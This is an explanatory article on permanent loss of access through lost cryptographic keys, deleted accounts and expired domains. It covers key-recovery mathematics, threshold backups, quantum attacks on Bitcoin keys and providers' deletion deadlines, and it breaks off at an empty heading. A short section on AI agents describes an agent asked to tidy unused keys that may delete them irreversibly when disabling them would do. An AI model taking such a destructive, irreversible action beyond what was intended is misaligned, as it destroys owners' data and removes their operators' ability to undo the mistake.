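# Permanent loss of access through lost keys, deleted accounts and expired domains

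## What permanent loss of access means

Permanent lockout is a state in which the rightful holder of data, money, an account or a name has no remaining way to regain access to it. This can happen even when the encrypted file is still intact on its disk, the coins are still recorded in the public ledger, or the web address still exists. The holder has usually lost a credential, which is anything that proves a right of access, such as a password, a key, a token or a registered device. Sometimes the account or registration itself is gone. People mostly lose access permanently by losing a cryptographic key, deleting an account, or letting a domain name such as example.com expire until someone else registers it.

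These losses are often linked. For example, a company's domain renewal might fail because the payment card on file has expired. The company's email runs on that domain, its cloud provider sends password resets to that email, and the cloud account holds the only key to its encrypted backups. If the company loses the domain, it could also lose access to the account and the backups.

The *Expired Registration Recovery Policy* of ICANN, the body that coordinates the internet's domain names, requires the seller of a domain to interrupt its DNS before deleting it after expiry. DNS is the directory that other computers use to find out where to deliver mail and web traffic, so mail to the domain stops arriving. The notice that the seller must send after expiry may then go to a mailbox that no longer receives anything, which is why ICANN recommends a second contact address on a different domain.

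An administrator who has forgotten the cloud password now asks for a reset. *Pre-hijacked accounts* (2022) describes the usual design, in which the service sends a secret code or link to the registered address and whoever receives it can set a new password. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, requires access to the account's email to reset the password for its main login, according to *Troubleshoot issues with the root user*. The company may not be able to read its backups either. According to AWS, a key set in the backup vault controls the encryption in its backup service, and if that key is in the locked account, the files are intact but unreadable. The company could have used a type of isolated vault for which AWS lets customers keep the key in a separate account.

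An AWS user seems to have been caught in something close to this loop. In the AWS question forum thread *Suspended AWS account root email broken because Route 53 domain stopped resolving*, the user reported that AWS would send its identity check only to an address on the dead domain, and would not change the address while the account was suspended. In another thread, *Proceed through forced password reset is required*, a user whose mail server had gone offline still controlled the domain, and so could point its mail at a temporary server, reset the password and get in. Both reports are unverified.

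### Secrets and records

Encryption scrambles data using a key, a very large number, so that only someone with the right key can make it readable again. In the simplest schemes, the same key encrypts and decrypts. Public-key cryptography uses a pair of keys: a public key that anyone may have, and a secret private key. Only the private key can decrypt what others have encrypted with the public key, or sign on the holder's behalf, which is the function cryptocurrency depends on. *Crypto Asset Custody Basics for Retail Investors*, by staff of the US securities regulator, the SEC, compares the public key to an email address and the private key to a password, though unlike a password, a private key cannot be changed or replaced once it exists. Many wallets (the programs or devices that hold private keys) also generate a recovery phrase, usually 12 or 24 words, from which the owner can rebuild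 the keys.

When a secret controls access, only someone who has the key can get in, whatever else a person can prove. A receipt, a passport or a court order does not help, because no clerk is in a position to act on it. BitLocker, the disk encryption built into Windows, has a 48-digit recovery key for when normal unlocking fails. Microsoft's *Back Up Your BitLocker Recovery Key* warns that its support staff cannot retrieve, provide or recreate a lost recovery key. The staff have nothing to hand over, and guessing the key would take longer than any owner could wait.

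Control by a record works differently, because somebody keeps a list that determines who the holder is. Domain names work this way. A registry runs a domain ending such as .com and keeps what ICANN calls the authoritative database of the names under it. According to ICANN, a registrar sells and renews those names and passes customers' changes on to the registry. The holder of a domain has an entry in that database and a contract with the registrar. Email and cloud accounts work in much the same way. Users usually prove their identity to the provider with a password, and the provider can issue a new one.

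A holder can sometimes appeal because a person or firm has the power to correct the list. For domains, the rules require the registrar to let the former holder restore an expired name during the redemption period, which is the last chance to do so. With most accounts, the holder depends on the provider's judgment. DLT, a reseller of AWS services, tells its customers that AWS Support may be unable to verify someone who has lost the main email address. An appeal can fail because the provider cannot tell the holder from an impostor, because it has already erased what the holder wants back, or because the name now belongs to somebody else under the same rules.

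Whether access depends on a secret or a record is determined more by how an asset is held than by what it is. A person who keeps bitcoin in their own wallet relies on a secret, while a person who leaves it with an exchange relies on an entry in the exchange's books. The exchange holds the keys, so its customer service can deal with a forgotten password. SEC staff point out that the customer may still lose everything if the exchange is hacked or goes bankrupt. Mixed arrangements are also common. According to Microsoft, a copy of a BitLocker recovery key may be stored in the owner's Microsoft account, in which case access to the secret depends on a record.

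The company's backups likewise depend on a key held in its cloud account. While the account exists, the company can regain access to it, and so to the key, by proving ownership. AWS warns that if the account closes, the keys in it become inaccessible. Once AWS has deleted a key, the company can't recover it even by proving that it owns the account.

### Nobody, nothing or a stranger

A lockout can end in three ways, and they call for different remedies.

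When the key to encrypted data is permanently lost, the data still exists, but neither the owner nor anyone else can read it. The loss can go unnoticed. After someone deletes the private key of an encryption key pair from AWS's key service, people outside the service who hold the public key can keep encrypting data with it. AWS notes that they get no warning or error, even though nobody will ever be able to decrypt that data.

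Loss of access can also be permanent because the provider has erased the data. According to Google's *Restore a recently deleted user*, administrators of company accounts have a short period to restore a deleted user, after which the data is gone. An owner who proves their identity the following month can't recover the data because Google no longer has it.

An owner who loses the only key to encrypted data has done by accident what a data centre does on purpose to its retired disks. The deliberate version is called cryptographic erasure, which makes encrypted data unreadable by destroying its key and leaving the data in place. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes the technique as common across encrypted media. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) defines sanitization as making access to the data "infeasible for a given level of effort". Deliberate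 deletion often comes with a deletion window, a period in which the provider can still restore the data, but there is no such period after a key is lost.

The remaining possibility is that a stranger now holds what the owner lost. Domains are the main example, and the harm can extend to other accounts because the new holder of a domain can also receive its mail. *Preventing Domain Resurrection Attacks* (2025), from PyPI, the public repository of Python software packages, explains how an attacker registers a lapsed domain, sets up a mail server, requests a password reset and takes over the account. A second login factor makes this harder, but older accounts may lack one. PyPI now stops trusting addresses whose domains have entered the redemption period, over 1,800 of them in the first months, and sends them no password resets. This protects everyone who installs the packages. It also prevents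 a rightful holder who let a domain lapse from resetting a password through that address, which is presumably part of why PyPI advises users to add a second address on another domain.

The outcome of a loss can change over time. For the first few weeks after the company's domain lapses, nobody receives its mail. Once someone else registers the domain, that person receives the company's mail, which may include the reset link for the cloud account.

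### Three questions

To tell whether a loss is final, ask:

1. Does the information needed for access still exist?
2. Does anyone still have the authority to restore access?
3. Has a deadline passed, or has a new holder appeared?

When a secret controls access to something, whether the loss is permanent depends almost entirely on whether any copy of the secret survives. Someone who loses a phone with a cryptocurrency wallet on it can still restore the wallet from a recovery phrase kept in a drawer. According to AWS's *Deleting keys*, deleting a key from the company's service for payment keys is irreversible unless a copy exists elsewhere.

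"The information needed" can include more than the key itself. In symmetric encryption, where the same key encrypts and decrypts, AWS ties each encrypted item to details unique to the key's entry in its service. If a customer deletes that entry, loading a saved copy of the key into a new entry will not make the old data readable.

For records, the other two questions matter more: whether the data still exists and whether anyone has the authority to restore access. A provider may have the authority to restore an account after its data is gone. Once a domain's redemption period has ended, a registrar may no longer have the authority to restore it, even with all the data intact.

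| Loss | Does the information exist? | Who could restore access? | Deadline or new holder? | When it becomes final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost wallet key | Only if a recovery phrase or another copy survives | Nobody, for coins in the owner's own wallet | No deadline; a thief with a copy can move the coins | When the last copy is gone |
| Encrypted disk | The scrambled data does; a recovery key may survive in an account or on paper | Nobody without a key; Microsoft cannot recreate one | No deadline on the disk, but the account with the copy may have one | When every working key is gone |
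| Deleted account | Until the provider erases it | The provider; Google may still recover a recent deletion | Yes, the deletion window | When the provider can no longer restore it |
| Expired domain | Yes, a name can always return to the registry's database | The registrar and registry, during the redemption period | Yes to both | When the right to restore ends; in practice, when someone else registers the name |

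The loss in the last row may not be permanent. ICANN's *Renewing Your Domain Name* tells holders that they will no longer be able to get the name back after the redemption period, but at that point they lose only their priority. The registry then releases the name to whoever registers it first, and the former holder can try to register it again or buy it from the new holder.

The test has a different result for each link in the company's case, and it also determines the order of recovery. The domain comes first because the registrar can still restore it, but only until the deadline. Once email works again, the company can reset its password and recover the account, then the key, then the backups. If a stranger has the domain, the company has to convince the cloud provider that it owns the account without the one proof the provider usually accepts. If the account has closed and the key is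 gone with it, renewing the domain restores only the company's email.

### Counting the ways back in

A table with one loss per row doesn't show how the losses are connected. Email accounts are particularly critical because people recover other accounts through them, as Hammann, Crabb and colleagues observe in *I'm Surprised So Much Is Connected*. *User Account Access Graphs* (2019) introduced a way to map all of a person's accounts, devices, credentials, keys and documents, with links showing which of these give access to others. Radomirović notes in *Formal Modeling with Account Access Graphs* that attackers have used some links to take over accounts, while owners have lost accounts and wallets because other links were missing.

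Büttner and Gruschka (2024), in *Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings*, turn the map into a number. In their example, a user can open an account with a remembered password plus either a tablet or a phone, or with the phone alone:

$$(\text{memory} \land (\text{tablet} \lor \text{phone})) \lor \text{phone}$$

Since the phone is enough by itself, the combination of memory and phone adds nothing, and the expression shrinks to

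$$(\text{memory} \land \text{tablet}) \lor \text{phone}$$

Each item then scores 1 divided by the number of times it appears. Items joined by "and" take the lowest score among them, and the scores of alternatives are added, so this account scores $\min(1,1) + 1 = 2$. The user can lose any one item and still get in, but would lose access if both the phone and the tablet were lost.

The company's cloud account also scores 2 if someone remembers the password, since the domain can deliver a reset link as well. The expression is $\text{memory} \lor \text{domain}$, and an administrator who knows the password can still log in if the domain lapses. But suppose the password is stored in a password manager that emails a login code to a company address. The expression becomes $(\text{memory} \land \text{domain}) \lor \text{domain}$, which reduces to $\text{domain}$. The score falls to 1 because both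 routes now depend on the domain.

Büttner and Gruschka left recovery through Apple's customer service out of their model because such a graph cannot easily express it. Their score therefore counts credentials but not help that someone might choose to give. This is sufficient for a wallet the owner holds, but the score may understate the chance of recovering an account that depends on a provider's record, to the extent that the provider's staff can and will help.

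### Where AI agents come in

An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to carry out tasks by calling tools, such as a command line or a cloud provider's interface. With the right permissions, an agent can renew a domain, replace a password or delete a key, so it can break any link in the company's chain.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) divides an agent's state into the information in its working context, which an operator can always cut back to an earlier point, and the changes it has made outside that context, which may or may not be reversible. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) stress that permission to call a tool does not establish whether anyone can undo a mistake made with it. In their experiments, recovery depended on what earlier state someone had saved and what had changed since. In AWS's key service, for example, an administrator can re-enable a disabled key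 or cancel a deletion during the waiting period, but AWS says nobody can recover a deleted key. An agent asked to tidy up unused keys may see both disabling and deleting them as ways to finish the job.

### Different evidence for different questions

Mathematics can show whether anyone could compute a lost key again, but estimating how often people lose keys takes surveys and measurements, which are only as good as their samples. Written rules set out what a provider promises or what ICANN requires, though a customer's experience can differ. The forum user with the dead domain reported that one AWS employee approved an exception for sending documents and another deleted the documents when they arrived. Reports like this can show which fact decided a case, but people with dramatic losses are more likely to write them. Tests of AI agents show how a system behaves in an environment that the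 testers built, usually with nothing real at stake. Incident reports cover agents that had real credentials, but they come only from people who noticed the damage and chose to publish.

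## Why a lost key cannot be computed again

A lost key is permanently lost only if there are too many possible keys to try and no quicker way to work it out from the data that remains. A bitcoin owner who loses a private key can often still find the matching public key in the ledger, and a company that loses the key to its backups still has the encrypted files. Anyone with this data could in principle try every possible key until one fits.

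### From private key to public key

Bitcoin's keys come from an elliptic curve called secp256k1, which is the set of points $(x, y)$ that satisfy

$$y^2 = x^3 + 7$$

when the arithmetic wraps around at a fixed prime number close to $2^{256}$, much as hours wrap around at 12. A rule for adding two points gives a third point on the curve. Everyone starts from the same published point $G$. The private key is a random whole number $d$, and the public key $Q$ is the result of adding $G$ to itself $d$ times, written $Q = [d]G$.

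A wallet can avoid doing all $d$ additions by doubling $G$ repeatedly to get $[2]G$, $[4]G$, $[8]G$ and so on, then adding up the points it needs. For example, $[20]G$ is $[16]G + [4]G$. This takes at most about 510 steps for any private key. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for working back from the point to $d$. Because of the wrapping, the point for $d+1$ is nowhere near the point for $d$, so a searcher can't tell whether a wrong guess was close.

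The best general attack looks for coincidences instead of guessing $d$ directly. The searcher picks pairs of numbers $a$ and $b$ and computes $[a]G + [b]Q$ for each. If two different pairs give the same point, then

$$[a]G + [b]Q = [a']G + [b']Q \quad\Rightarrow\quad d \equiv \frac{a - a'}{b' - b} \pmod n$$

where $n$ is the number of points. Dallaire-Demers, Doyle and Foo (2025), in *Brace for impact*, published a series of practice curves, the smallest of which has only 31 points. Suppose that on this curve $[5]G + [3]Q$ turns out to be the same point as $[20]G + [10]Q$. Then $5 + 3d$ and $20 + 10d$ must leave the same remainder when divided by 31, and the only private key for which they do is 20.

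This is much faster than trying every key because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of points. A searcher who has computed $W$ points has about $W^2/2$ pairs that might match, so a match becomes likely after roughly $\sqrt{n}$ points. For Bitcoin, $n$ is about $2^{256}$, so the attack needs about $2^{128}$ operations. A machine that did $10^{18}$ of them every second would need

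$$\frac{2^{128}}{10^{18}} \approx 3.4 \times 10^{20} \text{ seconds} \approx 10^{13} \text{ years,}$$

or almost 800 times the age of the universe.

Mathematics rules out anything much better for methods that only add and compare points. Guang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* that any two points such a method computes will coincide for at most one value of $d$, so a searcher with few points can only distinguish between few keys. Nobody has proved that a cleverer method, using some special feature of the curve, is impossible. The evidence against one is that people have searched for a long time without finding it. According to Dallaire-Demers and colleagues, two decades of engineering have made each step less work without reducing the number of steps below the square root. One record they list is a 112-bit curve that a team broke with a cluster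 of PlayStation 3 consoles. That took on the order of $7 \times 10^{16}$ operations, and a Bitcoin key would take about $5 \times 10^{21}$ times as many.

Recovering a private key takes fewer steps if part of it survives. When the searcher knows that the key lies in a range of $2^t$ numbers, a variant of the attack takes about $2^{t/2}$ steps. Someone with the first half of a 256-bit private key would need about $2^{64}$ steps, which is a lot of computation but possible. Dallaire-Demers and colleagues report that people had solved Bitcoin puzzles of this kind at 129 bits by 2025.

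### From ciphertext to key

Disk and backup encryption often uses AES-256, a symmetric cipher whose key is a random 256-bit number. AES-256 scrambles data in 128-bit blocks over 14 rounds, mixing in material from the key in each round. Changing one bit of the key changes about half the bits of the output, so a key with one wrong bit produces the same kind of nonsense as a completely wrong key.

AES also has no public key from which a searcher could build matching points, so the square-root attack cannot be used. The searcher has to try keys one by one, which takes about $2^{255}$ attempts on average. At $10^{18}$ attempts a second, that is about $2 \times 10^{51}$ years. If the company still had a readable copy of one of its encrypted files, it could recognise the right key but would not find it any sooner.

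A 256-bit AES key is therefore far harder to recover than a 256-bit Bitcoin key, even with a quantum computer. Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method, reduces the number of steps to about its square root. For AES-256 that leaves about $2^{128}$ steps, roughly as many as an ordinary computer needs to recover a Bitcoin key today.

### When only part of the secret is missing

Forgetting a password is usually a smaller problem than losing a key. The software turns the password into a key, so the searcher can guess passwords instead, and there are far fewer passwords than keys. Eight random lowercase letters allow about $2 \times 10^{11}$ passwords. Many programs deliberately make each guess slow, but even at 10,000 guesses a second a computer would try them all in eight months. Twelve random letters would take about 300,000 years at that rate. An owner who remembers that the password was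 a pet's name followed by a year has far fewer possibilities to try. In every case, the owner still needs the encrypted file.

The owner of a twelve-word recovery phrase can reconstruct it if only one word is missing. Each word comes from a list of 2,048, so it represents 11 bits, and twelve words make 132 bits. The wallet chooses 128 of these at random and calculates the other four from them as a checksum, which catches copying errors. If the owner knows the missing word's position, there are 2,048 candidates, of which about 128 (one in 16) will pass the checksum. The owner can then generate the wallet's addresses from each of these and look for one they have used. If the owner doesn't know the position, there are twelve times as many candidates, which a computer can still check easily.

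Each further missing word multiplies the work by 2,048. The times below assume a computer that tests 100,000 candidates a second:

| Missing words, positions known | Candidates after the checksum | Time to test all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2^{7}$ (128) | About a millisecond |
| 2 | $2^{18}$ | 3 seconds |
| 3 | $2^{29}$ | 1.5 hours |
| 4 | $2^{40}$ | 4 months |
| 5 | $2^{51}$ | 700 years |
| 6 | $2^{62}$ | 1.5 million years |
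| 12 | $2^{128}$ | $10^{26}$ years |

More hardware lets a searcher recover about one more missing word. Recovering a phrase is much easier when all twelve words are known but out of order than when five are missing, because twelve different words have only about 479 million orderings, and about 30 million of these pass the checksum. Some wallets also let the owner choose an additional passphrase. If the owner has forgotten that too, the searcher has to try every candidate phrase with every plausible passphrase.

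All these figures hold only if the wallet chose its phrase at random. If faulty software starts its random-number generator from a 32-bit number, it can produce only about 4.3 billion different phrases, no matter how long they are. The same computer could test all of them in 12 hours. An owner who knows which program made the wallet might therefore recover a completely lost phrase. But a thief could have run the same search at any time since the owner created the wallet, so the coins may well be gone.

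Some devices prevent guessing by destroying their own key after a fixed number of wrong attempts. A four-digit PIN has only 10,000 possibilities, but if the device allows ten guesses, a stranger has a 0.1% chance of getting in. After the tenth wrong guess, anyone trying to recover the data must search $2^{256}$ possible keys instead of 10,000 PINs. For the owner of such a device (the locked IronKey drive is the best-known example), remembering something about the PIN helps more than computing power. Someone who can narrow the PIN down to 20 equally likely candidates has an even chance with ten guesses. The limit only works if the chip enforces it. Someone who can copy the protected secret out of the device can guess on their own computer as often as they like.

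### Destroying a key on purpose

Cryptographic erasure also relies on the time it would take to find a missing key. A drive that has encrypted everything since its first use can make terabytes of data unreadable in a moment by overwriting one short key. An attacker would then need as long to decrypt the data as an owner who had lost the key.

Erasing data by destroying its encryption key fails in the same cases where an owner who lost the key could still recover data: someone kept a copy of the key, the key was not random, or some of the data was on the drive before encryption was switched on. The current US guidelines, which Chandramouli and Hibbard revised in September 2025, replace the 2014 edition. According to NIST, the revision widens the range of keys that an organisation may use for erasure, refers to an international standard for zeroization (wiping the key itself), and clarifies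 when an organisation may rely on a key that it manages outside the device. Such keys are a harder case because the outside system may have backups of them.

The guidelines define sanitization relative to a level of effort, and the effort needed to recover data can fall. Many systems encrypt each file with an AES key, then encrypt that key with a public key and store the encrypted key next to the file. Destroying the private key makes the file unreadable today. But if the public key is an elliptic-curve key, someone with a large enough quantum computer could calculate the private key from it and read the file.

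### Splitting a backup

Since nobody can recompute a lost key, the owner's only protection is a backup made beforehand. Each extra copy makes loss less likely but theft more likely. Threshold backup splits the secret into $n$ shares so that any $k$ of them can rebuild it, while fewer than $k$ reveal nothing about it.

The usual construction, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir devised, is simple when $k$ is 2. The owner draws a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the secret and gives out points on the line as shares. Two points determine a line, so any two shares are enough. With arithmetic that wraps around at 31, a secret of 20 and a slope of 7, the three shares are:

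$$f(1) = 27, \qquad f(2) = 3, \qquad f(3) = 10$$

Someone who has the first and third shares can calculate the slope as $(10 - 27)/2$, which is 7 in this arithmetic, and subtract it from 27 to get the secret, 20. Someone with only one share learns nothing about the secret, because every possible secret has exactly one line that also passes through that share's point. More computing power doesn't help, so this guarantee is stronger than the one for the key itself. For a larger threshold $k$, the owner uses a curve that takes $k$ points to determine.

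Suppose the owner loses each share with probability $p$ and a thief obtains each share with probability $q$, all independently. The owner can't rebuild the secret after losing at least $n - k + 1$ shares, and the thief can rebuild it with at least $k$:

$$P_{\text{loss}} = \sum_{i=n-k+1}^{n} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i} \qquad P_{\text{theft}} = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i} q^i (1-q)^{n-i}$$

For a 2-of-3 split with $p = 0.05$, the risk of loss is $3 \times 0.05^2 \times 0.95 + 0.05^3$, or 0.725%. If $q$ is also 5%, the options compare as follows:

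| Backup | Risk of permanent loss | Risk of theft |
|---|---|---|
| One full copy | 5% | 5% |
| Three full copies | 0.0125% | 14.3% |
| 2-of-3 split | 0.725% | 0.725% |
| 3-of-3 split | 14.3% | 0.0125% |
| 3-of-5 split | 0.116% | 0.116% |

Of these options, three full copies protect best against loss, but they nearly triple the risk of theft compared with one copy. A 3-of-3 split protects best against theft, but the owner is nearly three times as likely to be locked out. A 2-of-3 split reduces both risks to about a seventh of what they are with one copy.

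The benefit shrinks quickly if the same event can destroy several shares. Suppose each share still has a 5% risk of loss, but one percentage point of that comes from a single event that destroys all of them, such as a fire in the house where the owner keeps them. The probability of failure is then about 1.5% for the 2-of-3 split, twice as high as before, and about 1% for three full copies, 80 times as high as before. Shared causes needn't be physical. An owner might store the shares in three online accounts that all send reset codes to the same phone, or die without telling anyone how the shares fit together. A thief could also get two shares at once by breaking into a password manager that contains both.

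Another weakness is that the owner has to combine the shares on one device to use the key, and malware on that device could steal it. Bitcoin also allows coins that can be spent only with, for example, two signatures from three separate private keys. The risks of loss and theft follow the same formula, but the keys never have to be in the same place.

### What a quantum computer could recover

The figure of $2^{128}$ operations applies to ordinary computers. In 1994, Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that computes $d$ from $Q$ in vastly fewer steps. A quantum computer can work on a combination of many inputs, so the algorithm calculates $[x]G + [y]Q$ for all pairs of $x$ and $y$ at once. The results repeat in a pattern that depends on $d$. The quantum Fourier transform converts this pattern into two readable numbers, $u$ and $v$, with $v \equiv du \pmod n$. Dividing $v$ by $u$ modulo $n$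 gives the private key $d$.

Some lost bitcoin may be recoverable with a quantum computer. Blockworks' *The myth of ‘lost bitcoin’ in the age of quantum computing* says a lost coin "merely waits for someone to unlock it", but this can only be true of coins whose public key is exposed, because Shor's algorithm needs that key. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) identifies which coins these are. Bitcoin's earliest format, pay-to-public-key (P2PK), writes the public key directly into the ledger, and a little over 1.7 million bitcoin are still in that format. Later formats record only a hash of the key, which anyone can compute from the key but nobody can feasibly reverse, even with a quantum computer. The owner reveals the key when spending, so any coins held at an address that has already been spent from are exposed.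 Taproot, a format introduced in 2021, also exposes coins because it records a public key in the ledger.

Babbush and colleagues count about 6.9 million bitcoin with exposed public keys, roughly a third of the supply. About 2.3 million of these have not moved for at least five years. If an owner lost the key to an address with a hidden public key and never spent from it, a quantum computer would not recover the coins. Where the public key is exposed, the computer would recover only the private key for that public key, not a recovery phrase.

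No existing machine comes close to recovering even the exposed keys. A quantum computer's physical qubits make errors, so it has to combine many of them into each reliable logical qubit. *Quantum Horizon* (2026) estimates that the hardware of mid-2026 had roughly 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits and at most about a hundred logical ones. Babbush and colleagues, most of them at Google, estimate that an attack needs 1,200 logical qubits, fewer than 500,000 physical ones, and 90 million Toffoli gates, the operations that take up most of the running time. A machine that had done half the work in advance could find a private key about nine minutes after receiving the public key.

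The requirements have fallen fast. In 2022, a team estimated that a one-hour attack would need about 317 million physical qubits, according to *Quantum Horizon*. Google's group withheld its circuits for fear of misuse and published a cryptographic proof that they exist, but by June *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026) had openly described circuits with similar resource requirements. An open competition, described in *ECDSA.Fail* (2026), then invited anyone to improve the most resource-intensive part of the calculation, and Guang and colleagues report that entrants cut its resource score by 86%.

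Other designs need fewer qubits but assume hardware that is harder to build or slower. For a curve with keys as long as Bitcoin's, Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, estimate 10,000 to 26,000 qubits made from single atoms and a running time of 10 days at best. Experimenters have trapped about 6,100 atoms in one array, but have not computed on them. Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (October 2026), in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, estimate fewer than 30,000 qubits and about an hour for a Bitcoin key. Most of them work for Alice & Bob, which develops cat qubits, and their estimate assumes that one of the two main kinds of error never happens during the calculation. They say that even a much smaller test problem would need qubits that resist this error for about two months, far longer than anyone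 has measured.

In the most recent estimate, from November 2026, Guang and colleagues split the attack into 102 separate runs of 1,246 logical qubits and 11.9 million Toffoli gates each, and an ordinary computer combines the results. A quantum computer would then have to avoid errors for a much shorter time, but it would do almost nine times as much total work as in their baseline. All 563 of their trials recovered the key, but these were simulations on ordinary computers that sampled what ideal quantum runs would produce.

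Nobody can turn these estimates into a date with much confidence. Under their assumptions, Dallaire-Demers and colleagues expect a machine that can break a Bitcoin key to arrive between 2027 and 2033. The early end of that range looks optimistic, since *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) still describes current hardware as far from the required size. Babbush and colleagues warn against waiting for smaller keys to be broken first, because breaking a 32-bit key may pose nearly the same engineering problems as breaking a 256-bit one. They think old coins starting to move could be the first sign of such a machine.

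### Freezing, leaving or taking old coins

Once Bitcoin supports signatures that resist quantum computers, owners will be able to move their coins to new addresses only if they still have their keys. Developers, miners and users have to decide what should happen to the coins left behind, and a change would need broad agreement among them. According to Babbush and colleagues, an informal poll at a 2025 meeting in San Francisco found roughly equal support for leaving the coins alone, freezing them and slowing down their release.

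The argument for leaving the coins alone is that Bitcoin is supposed to let whoever has the key spend them, and that confiscating coins once would make it easier to do so again. An owner who finds the key on an old hard disk in twenty years could still spend the coins, unless someone with a quantum computer had already taken them. The drawback is that the coins would go to whoever built such a machine, possibly a criminal group or a hostile government, and large sales could lower the price for everyone else.

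Lopp, Papathanasiou and colleagues (2026) argue for a freeze in *Post Quantum Migration and Legacy Signature Sunset*. Their draft, BIP-361, would stop people from sending coins to vulnerable addresses about three years after the change takes effect. Two years later, Bitcoin would stop accepting today's signatures on their own. Lopp and colleagues argue that an attacker would gain at every other holder's expense, and that a fixed deadline would push exchanges and wallet makers to act in time. Dallaire-Demers co-wrote both the draft and the forecast of 2027 to 2033.

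A freeze would itself lock people out. An earlier version, *A Post Quantum Migration Proposal*, said holders who failed to upgrade "will certainly lose access" to their funds. The current draft warns only of "additional friction", because it adds a way to rescue frozen coins. Most wallets since 2012 have derived their private keys from a seed through a step that a quantum attacker can't reverse. An attacker could compute the key for one address but not the earlier secret it was derived from, so anyone who can prove they know that secret must be the genuine owner. Nobody has yet established how much of the supply this would cover. It wouldn't cover the P2PK coins, because an attacker could find out everything their owners know about the key. For these coins, Lopp and colleagues support a compromise called Hourglass, which would limit how quickly anyone can spend them, for example to one transaction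 per block (about ten minutes). Babbush and colleagues expect rival attackers to bid against each other for those transaction slots, which would pass some of the money to Bitcoin's miners.

The remaining option is to let others take the coins under legal supervision. Babbush and colleagues compare this to salvaging sunken treasure. A licensed operator would compute the keys, and the proceeds would enter the taxed economy instead of going to criminals. Existing law doesn't quite fit, because the US model law on unclaimed property assumes that a business is holding the property for its owner, and nobody holds a bitcoin in that sense. Babbush and colleagues also propose that operators send recovered coins to a separate ledger, where former owners could claim them with other evidence, such as a recovery phrase.

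Someone who has completely lost a key cannot recover their coins under a freeze, or under inaction unless they get access to a quantum computer before anyone else does. Only the separate ledger offers them another way to recover the coins, and it requires other proof of ownership. Lack of such proof is likely to be the main obstacle for the P2PK coins, most of which have not moved since 2009, before wallets used recovery phrases.

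## Deadlines for restoring accounts, stored keys and expired domains

If a provider or registry still has what the owner lost, recovery depends mainly on how soon the owner acts. Someone who deletes an account by mistake may have 60 days to restore it, a week, or no guaranteed period. The periods for stored keys and domain names vary just as much.

Providers and ICANN publish most of these periods, but many of their rules allow an action without requiring it. Under *Welcome to iCloud*, the agreement for Apple's online storage, Apple may delete a phone's backups if the phone hasn't made a new one for 180 days. An owner whose last backup is 200 days old may still find it there, but can't count on it. The rules also don't explain how support staff decide doubtful cases. The rules can change too, although Microsoft (2026) lists no new closure rules in its summary of the services agreement that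 took effect on 30 September.

### Deleted and inactive accounts

The time limit for restoring an account starts when the owner asks for deletion or, with some providers, when the owner has not used the account for long enough. The table covers personal accounts at Google, Microsoft, Apple, Facebook and the code-hosting site GitHub, as well as AWS cloud accounts.

| Provider | Time to reverse a deletion | Inactivity | What the owner loses | Can someone else take the name? |
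|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | No fixed figure | May delete after two years | Mail, files, photos, purchases | No, for Gmail addresses |
| Microsoft | 30 or 60 days, as the owner chose | May close after two years | Mail, files, purchases, game profile | No, for Microsoft's own email addresses |
| Apple | Only while Apple processes the request | May close after one year | Photos, documents, purchases | The old address can't open a new Apple account |
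| Meta (Facebook) | 30 days | No fixed period | Profile, posts, photos | No clear promise |
| GitHub | None promised | No fixed period | Repositories and their discussions | Yes, after 90 days |
| AWS | 90 days | Free-plan accounts close after at most six months | Everything stored in the account | The old address can't open a new AWS account |

Google's rules are the vaguest. *Recover a recently deleted account* warns that recovery doesn't always work and is more likely to succeed if tried early. Google's general retention policy gives the best indication of how long users have. Google usually takes about two months to remove deleted data, which often includes up to a month for recovery from mistakes. Copies can stay in its backups for up to six months, but Google keeps those to recover from its own disasters and doesn't offer to search them for users who change their minds.

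Deleting a Google account can also delete a business's servers. Google Cloud deletes every project that the account holder alone owns, unless the project belongs to an organisation. A developer who set up a small firm's servers under a personal account could delete them by closing that account after leaving the firm.

The inactivity rules give owners more time, but owners have to notice that the deadline is approaching. Google counts reading an email, watching a video or searching while signed in as activity, and exempts some accounts, such as those with a film purchase or a current subscription. It sends warnings to the account and to the recovery address, if there is one. Owners can also set up Google's Inactive Account Manager to notify a chosen person or share data with them after a period of inactivity.

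Microsoft (2019) requires users to sign in at least once every two years to keep an account, with exceptions for certain purchases, active subscriptions and unspent balances. The version of Microsoft's agreement that ConductAtlas tracks sets separate one-year inactivity limits for the mailbox and file storage, so someone who signs in only to play games could keep the account but lose their email. Microsoft also closes accounts that have been locked for more than two years, so users have two years to unlock them.

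Apple gives the least time to reconsider a deletion. It first verifies the request, which can take up to seven days according to *Delete or De-activate Apple ID iCloud account*, a user's summary of its rules. During this time, the owner can cancel by giving Apple Support the access code from the original request, according to a reply in *How can I cancel account deletion request before it's processed?* (2025). After that, Apple cannot reopen the account or restore the data. A clause quoted in *The service suspends your account after inactivity* (Privacy4All, 2025) also allows Apple to close an account after a year of inactivity, with 30 days' notice by email. Apple may also delete everything in an account when it receives the owner's death certificate, unless the owner named a legacy contact, who can then download certain data with a key and proof of death.

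AWS can set a deadline for deletion without a request from the customer or a long period of inactivity. A new customer on the free plan loses access after six months, or earlier if the free credit runs out, and then has 90 days to upgrade before AWS deletes the data.

Nearly all of these windows are meant for people who changed their minds and do little for people who lost their credentials. To reopen a Microsoft account, the owner has to sign in and enter a security code, and Microsoft does not allow its support agents to send password reset links or change account details. Google offers no phone support for sign-in problems. GitHub's support staff won't restore access for someone who has lost both their second login factor and all their recovery methods.

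### What users report

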